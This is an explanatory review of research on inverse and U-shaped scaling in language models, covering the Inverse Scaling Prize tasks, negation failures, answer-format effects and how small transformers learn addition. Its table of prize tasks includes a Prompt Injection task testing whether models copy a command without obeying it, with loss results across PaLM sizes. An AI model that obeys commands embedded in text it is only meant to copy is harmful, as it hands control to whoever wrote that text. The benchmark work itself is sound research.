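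Listing the legal moves prevents some spatial mistakes as well as formatting errors. A model might draw an invalid line, one that crosses itself or has a gap, because it has lost track of where the line is. The dip could therefore reflect some real difficulty keeping track of a path.

The step-by-step setting also lowered some scores. The 14-billion-parameter model scored below the 12.6% it had achieved in a single answer, which is part of the reason the curve no longer dips. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 21.6% to 16.0%. The researchers suspect that choosing one move at a time draws attention away from planning the whole route.

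In Spatial-Gym, random legal moves solve 2.4% of the puzzles, about the same as the smallest Qwen3 model. A program that takes the shortest route to the end point and ignores all rules except blocked edges solves 6.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model did better than either, but it solved only 2.2% when the researchers turned off its extended reasoning. At this size, reasoning changed the score more than going from the smallest model to the largest did.

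The training method may also matter. DeepSeek made another 32-billion-parameter model, R1 Distill, by training a Qwen model on the written reasoning of a larger model. It solved 5.2% of the puzzles in Spatial-Gym, about half as many as the Qwen3 model of the same size.

### Picking out the problems that larger models lose

Larger models can score better on a test overall and still do worse on some of its problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for such problems by giving 31 models 1,485 questions from five existing tests, including GSM8K, BoolQ and a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU.

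On 115 problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 percentage points. Their average lead on these problems was 28 points. The larger models were ahead by more than 5 points on 715 problems, or 48%.

The 28-point figure is inflated because Hakim used the same answers to choose the problems and to measure the gap. Suppose size makes no difference and every model has a 70% chance of getting each problem right. With the paper's ten small models and eleven large ones, the small ones would still lead by more than 5 points on about 45% of the problems. Their average lead on those problems would be about 18 points.

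The effect is stronger with fewer large models, and the paper lists only four with 70 billion parameters or more, compared with 19 small ones. With that split, chance alone would give an average lead of about 26 points, close to the 28 that Hakim reports. This is only an illustration, because real models differ in skill and tend to make the same mistakes. Still, neither the size of the gap nor the small models' lead on all 115 problems is good evidence that large models have a real disadvantage.

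Hakim attributes the losses to larger models writing too much and making mistakes as they do. To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, using both the ordinary prompt and prompts that asked for a short answer.

| Prompt | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answer | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Final answer only | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

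Short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. On the GSM8K and MMLU problems, the large models overtook the small models. The large models did worse when they had to give only the final answer, which suggests that some working helped.

Selecting the problems this way could produce a similar pattern. In the example with 19 small and four large models, a fresh attempt at the chosen problems would raise the large models' average by about 22 points and lower the small models' by about 4, even if the new prompt had no effect. But selection does not fully explain Hakim's result, because two of his four large models had fewer than 70 billion parameters and should not have influenced the choice of problems. A better test would be to choose the problems using one group of models and measure the gap in another, or to try short answers on all 1,485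 problems.

For multiple-choice questions, the short-answer prompt asked for a letter as well as limiting length. The scoring program looked for a letter, but the ordinary prompt did not ask for one. On the two multiple-choice tests with the most selected problems, the gap fell from 71 to 19 points and from 56 to 22. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", the gap did not shrink. Hakim thinks BoolQ questions need longer answers because the model has to combine several sentences of a passage. The results fit at least as well with the idea that large models benefited from being told what form of answer to give.

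The main test also limited answers to 512 tokens and counted replies without a recognisable answer as wrong, so a short-answer prompt would help any model that had been reaching the limit. Hakim treats the reduction in the gap as an upper bound because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to write too much.

### Formats that handicap small models

In the Qwen3 cases, the required answer format may have hurt a larger model more than a smaller one, but the reverse is more common. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters put only 47% of its answers in the required format, compared with 98% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

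In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed the idea of task demands from research on children. A child may know the answer to a question but fail because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. They expected such demands to hurt small models most, and tested this on 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

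In one experiment, the models had to continue a pattern of digits. The harder format required them to write the missing digits. In the easier one, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that the model gave to a fixed set of possible answers. They measured the gap between the formats in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's accuracy. If a small model gets 10% right when writing and 40% when choosing, the gap is 1.8. For a larger model that gets 70% and 85%, it is 0.9.

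The gap shrank as model size increased. Guessing may explain part of this, because it helps a weak model choose from a list but hardly helps it write the digits. Two other experiments avoid that problem. One measured the probability a model gave to the right last word of a passage, either directly or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. The other compared a model's probabilities for a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence with its answer when asked which was correct. In both, asking the question hurt small models more than large ones, although the grammar result was only just statistically significant.

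The pattern did not hold in the Pythia family, where the gap in the digit task stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because its developers trained it on far less text than the other families.

More training had a similar effect to larger size. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. Its ability to continue digit patterns appeared earlier in training when the test format was easier. A demanding format can therefore make a skill seem to appear later in training, or at a larger size, than a simpler format would.

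The fourth experiment used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. The difference between formats did not depend significantly on model size, and larger models did not generally do better. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer, so an easier format did not help them. The small models slightly preferred $1.50 to $3, although they often gave some other answer when they had to write one.

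## Tasks built to make larger models fail

In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for sets of questions on which larger models do worse. Several later studies of inverse and U-shaped scaling use the winning tasks.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The contest ran in two rounds from 27 June to 27 October 2022. According to *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* in Communications of the ACM, its organisers asked the public for examples because they had found it hard to think of their own. They offered a top prize of $100,000 and smaller prizes of $20,000 and $5,000.

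The organisers describe the rules and results in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Each entry needed at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. Entrants could therefore adjust a task until larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. To catch tasks that only exploited quirks of GPT-3, the organisers also ran the tasks on models that entrants could not use. These were Gopher and Chinchilla, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and unreleased models from the developer Anthropic. They also tested GPT-2, OPT, and versions of the GPT-3 and Anthropic models with extra training based on human ratings.

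Hired workers answered at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, an entrant could produce inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong.

The contest drew 99 entries. Eleven won $5,000 each, and none met the criteria for a larger prize, often because the entry did not show that the failure would matter in the real world.

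| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | strong prior |
| Resisting Correction | repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | strong prior |
| Memo Trap | give a famous quotation a different ending | strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | copy or capitalise a command without obeying it | strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | accept "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" as valid | unwanted imitation |
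| Sig Figs | round to a number of significant figures | distractor task |
| NeQA | answer a question that contains "not" | distractor task |
| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern when told to | distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | pick the new fact that would help answer a question | distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | misleading examples |
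| Repetitive Algebra | solve an equation after repetitive examples | misleading examples |

A strong prior is a pattern learned from the training data that outweighs the prompt. Unwanted imitation means copying human errors common in that data. A distractor task is an easier task, hidden in the question, that leads to the wrong answer. Misleading examples have correct answers that also fit a wrong rule.

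In ten of the tasks, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. Prompt Injection is scored by the model's loss on the correct continuation.

### The four numerical tasks

In one Redefine prompt, the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. The correct answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual value will choose 3. In another, the model must treat a sum as text, so the first digit of 50+47 is 5, even though the total is 97. In every family the organisers tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The organisers suggest that larger models have learned the usual meanings more firmly, which makes those meanings harder to override.

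In one Sig Figs question, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant figures. The right option is 94000 and the wrong one is 93786.33, which has two decimal places. The smallest models did no better than guessing, and accuracy in most model families fell well below 50% as size increased. The proposed explanation is that models round to decimal places instead. But the wrong option also tends to be longer and to contain a decimal point, so a model could choose it without doing any rounding. Gabriel Recchia, who wrote the task, mentions both features in *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers' announcement of the second-round winners.

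In Repetitive Algebra, the model sees ten solved equations and then has to solve another, such as −11 = c − 50, where c is 39. The first nine solved equations also have the answer 39, but the tenth has the answer 35, and the model must choose between the two. A model that copies the most common answer will therefore be right, while one that copies the latest answer will be wrong. Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, Gopher and the Anthropic models, but not in every model family. Where it fell, the reason may be only that larger models copy the latest answer instead of the most common one, not that they are worse at algebra.

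Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. One bet has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. Its expected value, the average result over many such bets, is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70

In the ten solved examples before the question, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can match all ten answers by looking only at the outcome. That rule gives the wrong answer to the question itself, where a bad bet happens to win. Accuracy in every model family started near 50% and dropped below it at around 10^22 training operations.

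These causes are interpretations, and they are not sharply separated. The announcement used Redefine as an example of a hard task that contains an easier one, but the later paper lists it in the strong-prior group.

### The PaLM follow-up

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, gave all eleven tasks to PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose at every step on Repetitive Algebra.

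The table shows the four numerical tasks and NeQA. The last two columns give the largest model's accuracy with one added example, first showing only the answer and then also showing the working.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, answer shown | 540 billion, working shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
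| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | 72.8% | 43.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |

The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks with U-shaped curves, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On the other four, including NeQA, accuracy recovered only part of what it had lost, so a U-shape does not mean that the largest model had solved the task.

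Wei and colleagues count Prompt Injection among the four tasks on which results kept getting worse as models grew, but its loss rose from 0.3 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7 in the largest model, which could also be called a U-shape. The smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so it is not perfectly comparable to them.

Average accuracy on the ten two-choice tasks was 53%, 36%, 40% and 56% at the four model sizes. Much of that dip comes from Modus Tollens, where accuracy fell from 100% to exactly zero between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that switched from always answering "Yes" to always answering "No" would show this drop even if its logical ability had not changed.

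When each question came with one randomly chosen solved example, accuracy no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. The trend became U-shaped on three of them and roughly flat on Redefine, at 65% to 69%. The choice of example also mattered. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24% with random examples but 0.2% when every question came with the same one.

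Prompts with a worked example raised the largest model's accuracy on NeQA from 62% to 89%, and all four models scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. On Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra, these prompts lowered the largest model's score. Wei and colleagues scored the answers to these prompts by exact match instead of comparing the probabilities of the two options, so some of the lost points may come from badly formatted answers. Telling the models to think step by step, without an example, clearly helped on only two of the ten tasks, and the models often wrote no reasoning at all.

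### Negation and the distractor account

To explain why accuracy falls and then recovers, Wei and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the distractor. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which leads them to the wrong answer, while large models can ignore it and do the real task. They called this explanation speculative and did not test it. They listed a possible distractor for each of the eleven tasks but left the reasons for U-shaped scaling to future work.

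NeQA allows a more direct test because it combines two skills that researchers can measure separately. Its questions are ordinary two-choice questions with a "not" added, which swaps the right and wrong answers. For example, if the question is "A beagle is not a type of ...?" and the options are "dog" and "pigeon", the right answer is "pigeon". A model that knows about beagles but overlooks the "not" will choose "dog".

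Let q be the chance that the model would answer the plain question correctly, and s the chance that it heeds the "not". It can reach the right answer in two ways. It may know the plain answer and reverse it, or it may overlook the "not" and also get the plain question wrong. If the two skills are independent, then

accuracy = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

| Model | q | s | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
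| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 1 × 0.5 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 26% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 + 0.05 × 0.05 | about 90% |

Accuracy falls before it rises, even though both skills improve at each step. Gains in plain knowledge lower the score when s is below 0.5 and raise it when s is above 0.5. A score far below 50% is therefore a sign that the model knows the plain answers.

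Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, proposed this formula and measured both skills in OpenAI models. To estimate s, they tested how accurately a model told plain questions from negated ones, then rescaled the result so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The table compares the scores calculated from their measurements using the formula with the actual scores on 100 NeQA questions, asked without solved examples.

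| Model | Plain questions | Telling plain from negated | NeQA, from formula | NeQA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 47% | 50% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 61% | 22% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 76% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| Instruction-trained Davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| Instruction-trained Davinci, version 2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| Instruction-trained Davinci, version 3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

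For Curie, the rescaled s is negative, so the calculation uses zero. The formula fits the original GPT-3 models well, and their accuracy on NeQA falls as their accuracy on the plain questions rises. It fits the instruction-trained models much less well. Version 2 nearly always detected negation in a question but was evidently worse at applying it, since its NeQA score was 29 points below the formula's figure, a gap of about six standard errors. Zhang and colleagues offered the formula to explain the curve's shape and did not expect it to predict exact scores.

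The recovery in this table also comes from later versions of Davinci, so it is evidence about training more than about size.

Two other results support the two-skill explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that, as models grew, accuracy on negated questions fell fastest in the groups of questions where accuracy on the plain versions rose fastest. The contest organisers also tested Anthropic's models at different points in training. Accuracy on NeQA fell as training went on, even with model size held fixed, as expected if models learn the plain facts before they learn to understand negation.

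The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on reviews, each followed by a sentence that said whether the review suggested something good or bad. When 0.01% of these sentences contained "not", larger models did worse at completing negated sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with size, and at 1% it rose throughout. More passes through the same data had a similar effect to raising the percentage. Accuracy on sentences without "not" always rose with size, so the amount of training on negation determined whether accuracy on negated sentences dipped.

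In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the competing skills inside six open-weight models. They gave the models pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation still moved the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

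Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, in the later layers, and accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They concluded that these layers promote a shortcut, such as answering "bird" when asked for an animal that cannot fly, which overrides the model's own processing of "not". The improved figures are somewhat inflated because they use the starting layer that worked best for each model. The study did not compare sizes within a model family, so it supports the idea of competing skills but not the full explanation of the U-shaped curve.

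A similar conflict appears with the word "few". Communications of the ACM describes a study by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen, who compared sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". Larger models did worse at predicting a sensible last word. Michaelov thinks this is because the larger models had learned the link between squirrels and nuts more strongly, not because they were worse at understanding "few".

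### Selection of the tasks

The contest's results are less likely to be due to chance than those from Hakim's 115 selected problems, because the organisers tested the tasks on model families that entrants had not used to develop them. Most of the winning tasks showed inverse scaling in most of those families, which is strong evidence that real dips in accuracy can occur on questions people find easy.

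The Inverse Scaling Prize does not show how often larger models do worse than smaller ones, because entrants wrote tasks they expected larger models to fail and the organisers gave prizes to those that worked. The 11 winners out of 99 entries don't give a useful rate either, since the judges also considered how important each task was. The organisers concluded in their paper, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, that "robust inverse scaling is rare and idiosyncratic". On ordinary tests of models that read both images and text, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared models within the same family and found that the smaller one answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons.

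Zhang and colleagues narrowed the selection further by drawing their 100 questions from those whose plain versions showed clear improvement with model size, to make the trend on the negated versions easier to see. The depth of the dip in their results is therefore not typical even of NeQA as a whole.

### Results from newer models

GPT-4 reversed several declines, scoring 100% on Hindsight Neglect and nearly 100% on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, however, it did worse than every GPT-3 model. A commenter on the prize announcement wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 to avoid these mistakes, and suggested keeping half the tasks secret in future contests.

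In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues ran nine of the tasks on three reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They left out Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. All three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The tasks had been public for about two years by then, so some of this success could have come from training on them.

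The experiment varied the length of the models' reasoning, not their size. Longer reasoning helped or made little difference on most of the tasks. One exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

Gema and colleagues also built new tasks, including a counting question whose answer is 2. The prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4, a larger Anthropic model, was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. When the prompt contained five irrelevant statements and the researchers did not set the amount of reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 was about 70% for its shortest responses and 30% for its longest. The length may not have caused the errors, since a model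 may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1 showed no such pattern.

Very small models still have trouble with NeQA. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 38%, well below chance. Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, had scored about 50%, so better training may have moved the dip in accuracy to smaller models. However, the tests used different prompts, and Llama may also have lost points for the form of its answers. After extra training on sentences with and without negation, the best 3-billion-parameter model scored 73%.

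## Training experiments: why size helps and when a small model is enough

GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got only about 80% of three-digit additions right. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, gave 1,000 sums of that length to Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and it answered all of them correctly.

But their test was much easier. They used only sums in which no column adds up to 10 or more, such as 347 + 231, so the model never had to carry a 1. With random digits, the chance of no carry is 55% for one column and 0.55^3 = 17% for all three. About five-sixths of GPT-3's random problems would therefore have been excluded, and carrying was one of GPT-3's weak points.

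Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) provide a fairer comparison in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the range Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3's two-digit problems.

| Model | Parameters | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 11.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 55.5% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 77.2% |
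| GPT-J | 6 billion | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 98.0% |

The prompts differed, and GPT-3's scores depended heavily on the prompt, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 98%. Models of similar size can evidently differ greatly at addition, so something other than the number of parameters must matter. The models in the table differ in too many ways to show what it is. Researchers can find out through training experiments, where they choose what to change.

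### Small models with better examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters only on arithmetic. It was less than a thousandth of the size of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. For addition, they trained it on up to 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits, about 1% of the possible sums, and tested it on different ones.

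When the training examples had the ordinary form, such as 128+367=495, accuracy levelled off at about 87%. When the researchers wrote the answers backwards, so that 495 became 594, the same model reached 99.97%.

The order matters because a model writes from left to right. In the ordinary form, it has to start with the hundreds digit, which can depend on every digit in the question. The answer to 128+367 starts with 4, but the answer to 128+372 starts with 5 because of a carry that begins in the units column. In the backwards form, each new digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before. The backwards examples also had a marker symbol at each end, in place of padding that had helped with both forms, so digit order may not explain the whole gap.

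Lee and colleagues also trained the model on examples that included the working.

| Form of the answer | Training examples needed for near-perfect accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reached with 10,000 |
| Backwards | about 4,000 |
| Digit sum and carry for each column | 2,000 |
| Every step in detail | 1,000 |

Examples with working are longer, so fewer examples do not necessarily mean less text. The steps did not have to be correct. When the researchers replaced the digit sums and carries with random numbers, the model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy.

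With answers written backwards, accuracy rose from almost nothing to almost 100% between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, with no change in model size. Lee and colleagues compare this to filling in a table with a row and a column for each number. An addition table is so regular that known entries determine missing ones. For example, 48+76 must equal (48+10) + (20+76) − (20+10), which is 58 + 96 − 30 = 124. Hardly any gaps can be filled this way until the number of known entries passes a threshold, after which almost all of them can. For two-digit sums, both the model and a standard algorithm for completing such tables began to succeed at about 1,500 known entries out of 10,000.

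The comparison explains why learning might be sudden, but the model did more than complete a table. The algorithm can't recover a row with no entries, while the model remained almost perfect when half the three-digit numbers never appeared in its training sums. It had more trouble when one digit was missing from one position. In the backwards form, after training without any 5s in the units column, it correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 there. It also failed on numbers longer than those in training, so it had not learned a general method of addition.

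In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026), a model with 86 million parameters learned to add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers of up to three digits. Its 90,000 training examples were questions in Indonesian with worked answers, and covered less than 5% of the possible problems. The model correctly answered more than 80% of 10,000 problems that were not in the training data.

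The worked answers followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that adds from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. To add 478 and 256:

1. Hundreds: 4 + 2 = 6. The running answer is 6.
2. Tens: 7 + 5 = 12. Add 1 to the 6 and write 2, which gives 72.
3. Units: 8 + 6 = 14. Add 1 to the 2 and write 4, which gives 734.

This addresses the same difficulty as writing the answer backwards does, because the model can revise its early digits in the working before it gives a final answer.

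Accuracy rose from less than 10% to about 60% in the middle of training. To see what had changed, Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked the model's access to particular steps of its working. Even before the rise, blocking a step that the next one depended on did more harm than blocking an irrelevant one, so the model had already learned how the steps fit together. But it still got many of the one-digit sums wrong, and a single mistake made the final answer wrong. As it got better at these sums, more of its final answers were correct.

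The model also beat several larger ones on the same test. However, the questions were in Indonesian and closely matched the small model's training examples, while the larger models had no such preparation, which weakens this evidence.

### Competition between common and rare tasks

A model that trains only on sums can use all its parameters for them. A general model has to learn sums alongside everything else in its training text, where sums may be rare. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that this competition for parameters is one reason size helps.

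They began with a simplified model that learns several tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, the pieces of information it uses to make predictions. They proved that the best use of that room is to keep the features with the highest utility:

u = π × λ

Here π is the share of training examples that belong to the task, and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features will therefore keep only the common task's first four, while one with room for five will also keep the rare task's best feature.

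Training on more examples of the rare task can have the same effect as giving the model room for more features. If the rare task's share of the examples rises to 30%, its best feature has a utility of 0.3, second only to the common task's 0.7, so a model with room for two features will keep it.

The simplified model also shows how a small model can repeatedly learn a rare task and forget it. A batch of rare examples moves the parameters towards the rare task, and the common examples that follow move them back. If each later update removes 2% of what the model gained, only 13% remains after 100 updates. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missing examples all at once, so the total stayed the same. Narrow models learned the task briefly after each batch and then forgot nearly all of it. Wide models kept some of the gain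 and built on it with the next batch.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the design of the open-weight OLMo family. They mixed two invented tasks into ordinary training text. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary words, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to determine whether the first of two words had the lower value. In the other, it had to add the two words' values, wrapping round at 100, and give the word for the result. If two words stood for 60 and 70, the answer was the word for 30.

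The invented tasks could not occur in the ordinary text, so the researchers controlled exactly how often the model saw them. The rate ranged from about 1,000 examples in every training batch to one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller ones needed. They also did well on pairs of words they had not seen together in training, so they had learned the hidden values and not only the examples. On the addition task, only the larger models did well on unseen pairs, and only when examples were more frequent.

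The evidence for forgetting is less direct in these models than in the simplified one. When 100 examples of the comparison task arrived together every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned. In a model with about 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pushed the neurons most involved in the task along the same direction as updates from the task itself, so the two interfered. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the two kinds of update were almost unrelated. These results fit the account of learning and forgetting, but they do not show the whole cycle.

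Lee and colleagues observed forgetting more directly in their small arithmetic model. They first taught it sums of up to three digits in the ordinary form, then trained it on four-digit sums alone, and it entirely lost the ability to do the shorter ones. A model that had learned with detailed working kept that ability, so the way a skill is taught affects how well it survives later training.

Competition could also explain why GPT-J added so much better than a GPT-3 model of about the same size, if sums were more common in GPT-J's training text. This is only a guess, and checking it would require counting the sums in both models' training data. Huang and colleagues present competition as one of several explanations. Larger models can also represent more complicated rules and learn more from each example.

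### How trained models add

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the lists for 0 to 99 fit a helix. The number's position along a line gives its rough size, and its positions on several circles give remainders. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle works like a dial. On the dial that repeats every 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 8, 48 and 98 all point the same way. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles. For 48 + 76:

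| Dial repeats every | Angle for 48 | Angle for 76 | Total, less full turns | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | remainder 4 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | last digit 4 |
| 100 | 172.8° | 273.6° | 86.4° | last two digits 24 |

A rough estimate from the line is then enough to distinguish 24 from 124. Neighbouring numbers on the largest dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error there could turn 24 into 23 or 25. The dial that repeats every 10 helps correct this because it places them 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. This method needs no separate step for the carry, because the largest dial already includes it.

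To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal record of a number with one calculated from the helix alone. This restored most of the original record's effect, scoring 7.2 against 8.3 on their scale. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as whole-number division, so it is probably not the only way the model stores numbers.

Other researchers describe the same process as a collection of partial rules. Baeumel and colleagues summarise earlier work that found neurons that respond when an answer falls in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. Several of these rules together can identify an answer that no single rule could. If the total is between 120 and 129, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and is even, it must be 124. These rules overlap with the dials, since a neuron that responds to even totals is responding to the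 dial that repeats every 2.

In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. To test this, they transferred neuron activity between sums. For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but set its units neurons to their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are separate, only the last digit should change, giving 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, the model gave exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time when they changed the units neurons, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds.

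The separation is therefore partial. Together, the groups include about 60% of the neurons in the layers concerned. The researchers found similar groups in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, though the swaps succeeded less often in that model. At least in these two models, the larger one does not seem to do addition in a fundamentally different way.

Carries seem to depend on other parts of the network. When Baeumel and colleagues transferred the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the model favoured 572 much more than 582. The 572 has the new last digit but not the carry. A perfect score on sums without carries is therefore good evidence that a model can add each column, but little evidence of whether it can carry. Llama 3.1 8B's 98% on all two-digit sums is better evidence that it can carry.

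A model may also change its method as numbers get longer. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on adding two numbers, using every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it was higher when the longer number came first, even though order doesn't affect the sum.

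They then measured which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, contributed most to the right answer. The results fell into three groups: sums of two numbers of equal length, sums in which one number has a single digit, and all other sums. Which heads contributed most therefore depended more on the combination of lengths than on length itself. A model that has mastered adding two four-digit numbers may need different heads to add a six-digit number and a three-digit number.

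Sun and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared only attention heads, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other layers do most of the adding in GPT-J. Length may change how Gemma gathers the digits rather than how it adds them.

### Repeated runs near a threshold

In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, some training runs succeeded while others with the same model size failed. When results vary like this, a study with only one model per size can show a false drop in accuracy as well as a false jump.

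Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average over many runs | 22% | 39% | 56% | 73% |
| One run per size, example A | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| One run per size, example B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each step, but no single run scores close to it. Example A looks like an ability that emerges at size 3, and example B looks like a U-shape. With these probabilities, a study that trains one model per size has a 54% chance of showing a single clean jump and a 39% chance of showing at least one dip.

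Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models at each size to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. When they plotted accuracy against size for each random seed separately, some seeds showed a sudden jump and others an almost straight line.

The counting task also produced a dip in accuracy that was not an accident of single runs. As the researchers widened the models without adding layers, average accuracy over all the runs fell and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, so the average fell because a larger share of runs failed. Looking only at the average, a reader couldn't distinguish this from a general loss of skill.

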